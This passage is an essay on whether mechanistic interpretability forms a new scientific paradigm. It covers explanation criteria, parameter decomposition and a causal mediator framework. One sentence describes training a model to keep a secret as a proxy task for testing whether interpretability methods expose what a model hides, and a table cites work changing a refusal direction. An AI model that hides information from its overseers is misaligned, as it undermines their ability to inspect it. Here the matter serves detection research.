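- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives the steps from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. A general law is not enough. "Metals expand when heated" states a law, while an explanation of this kind would say that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
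- **Falsifiable:** as the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it, the explanation yields testable predictions.

We can apply these requirements to a probing study, a patching study and a circuit study described earlier:

| Requirement | Ravichander and colleagues: number in LSTMs | Vig and colleagues: gender bias in GPT-2 | Wang and colleagues: choosing a name |
|---|---|---|---|
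| Model-level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ontic | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Causal-mechanistic | No | In part | Mostly |
| Falsifiable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, say that an activation represents a property only if it meets three conditions. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the activation misrepresent the property. Ravichander and colleagues tested only the first condition. The grammatical number they found may be a real variable in the network's computation or merely something a probe can extract, so the "ontic" entry is uncertain.

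Vig and colleagues also tested the other two by patching neurons. This showed that particular neurons had an effect, but it did not show the steps between them. Wang and colleagues named those steps, but they left the feed-forward layers unexplained and found that their circuit was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit gave nearly the same final scores as the whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness, but they also ask for explanatory faithfulness, which means the explanation must predict the activations at each layer. Few explanations of large language models come close to this standard, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one account of how a network learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, meets it.

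The definition makes clear what researchers should aim for, but it doesn't separate the newer community from the older one. Lakretz and colleagues' account of number units in an LSTM fits it about as well as the name circuit does. Most famous work in mechanistic interpretability fails if "without unexplained gaps" is a strict condition, and if partial explanations count, NLP researchers were already producing some in 2019 and 2020. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach no prestige to the label and say that other kinds of interpretability may be just as useful.

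Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the field depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm assures scientists that their problems have stable solutions, but in mechanistic interpretability this is still a conjecture. To support it, they adapt an argument from the philosophy of science: if an explanation keeps predicting a network's activations correctly, it would be a miracle if it were far from the truth. The argument needs a restriction, because the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues succeeded even on random networks, so success alone doesn't show that an explanation is close to the truth.

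### Giving up complete reverse engineering

The aim of reverse engineering a whole network could also set mechanistic interpretability apart, but Google DeepMind's team gave it up as its main goal in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for a larger goal. For example, researchers who want to discover what a model is hiding could train a model to keep a secret and see whether their methods reveal it. The team acknowledges that this programme includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's own hopes had already become more modest. The summary of an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025 says that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful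 when combined with other techniques.

This looks more like Kuhn's second way out of a crisis, in which researchers leave a problem to people with better tools, than like a new paradigm. The team has decided that other work is a better use of its time, but it has not shown that complete reverse engineering is impossible, and it had pursued that older aim in language models for only a few years.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that scientists can rarely say in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what people would do with their theories, especially before they had developed them. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep the older aim, but it doesn't show whether they will find a comparable theory of neural networks.

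Potts is optimistic because people built these networks and can inspect them completely, which should make them easier to understand than living things. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey, argues that because experiments on neural networks are easy, the ideas borrowed from neuroscience may themselves be inadequate if researchers have still not got very far with them. Slow progress isn't enough to tell who is right, because the models are also very large and the research is young.

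### Taking the weights apart

Sharkey and his colleagues still want to find a network's mechanisms, but they start from its weights instead of its activations. Their approach, parameter decomposition, writes all the weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

The components should be minimal, meaning the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. In Sharkey's example, if one component stores the knowledge that the sky is blue, removing that component should not change how the network handles texts that don't use this knowledge.

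The noun vectors from the first section give a small example. Suppose a layer has two outputs, one for grammatical number and one for whether a noun names an object or an animal. Its weights split into two components:

P₁ = [0.6, 0.8; 0, 0]

P₂ = [0, 0; 0.8, −0.6]

The semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix. For "keys", (2.2, −0.4), P₁ gives (1, 0) and P₂ gives (0, 2), so the layer needs both. For the vector (0.6, 0.8), which is plural but neither object nor animal, P₂ gives (0, 0), so we can remove P₂ for this input. Splitting P₁ into two equal halves would also preserve the sum, but every plural noun would then need an extra component, which the minimality requirement rules out.

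On this view, mechanisms are the basic units of a network, and a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey hopes this will solve several problems with SAEs. The components must add up to the original weights, so a mechanism can't simply be missing. A mechanism that spans several layers can also be a single component.

Not all of his readers were convinced. Shai asked how decomposing weights differs in principle from decomposing activations. Another pointed out that the sum can be exact even if one large component contains everything nobody can explain, much like the "error" nodes in attribution graphs. A third asked what happens when two unrelated mechanisms both need the full strength of the same weight, since the method might then return the whole model as one component.

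Sharkey did not claim to have started a third wave. When he wrote in 2025, the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show that they solved these problems in practice. If they do solve them, the change in basic units would be closer to Kuhn's idea of new fundamentals than another kind of SAE would be. Studying weights is not new, since Lakretz et al. and Elhage et al. had already done it.

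### One causal framework for old and new work

Mueller and colleagues try to describe the older and newer work together. They treat interpretability as a search for the right mediator, the part of a model through which the input affects the output. The mediator can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole activation vector or a direction. Pairs of studies described earlier fit this scheme regardless of what their authors called the work:

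| Mediator | Older study | Newer study |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Lakretz and colleagues (2019) set single LSTM units to zero | Yao and colleagues (2026) traced agreement to 18 neurons and a head |
| Attention head | Voita and colleagues (2019) removed heads from a translation model | Wang and colleagues (2022) tested 26 heads as a circuit |
| Activation vector | Geiger and colleagues (2020) swapped vectors between sentences | Meng and colleagues (2022) restored vectors after adding noise |
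| Direction | Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased grammatical directions | Arditi and colleagues (2024) changed a direction for refusal |

In each row, the newer study investigates more or tests a different behaviour, but it is recognisably the same kind of experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new paradigm replaced an old one around 2020. The framework is less useful for studies that only describe activations, such as most early probing, until someone adds an intervention.

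Researchers can also share a framework without having a paradigm. The electricians before Franklin shared a general philosophy of matter, and most of them read each other's work, but Kuhn found only a "family resemblance" between their theories. Interpretability researchers can similarly agree that mediators matter and still disagree about whether to look for neurons, directions, SAE features or components of the weights.
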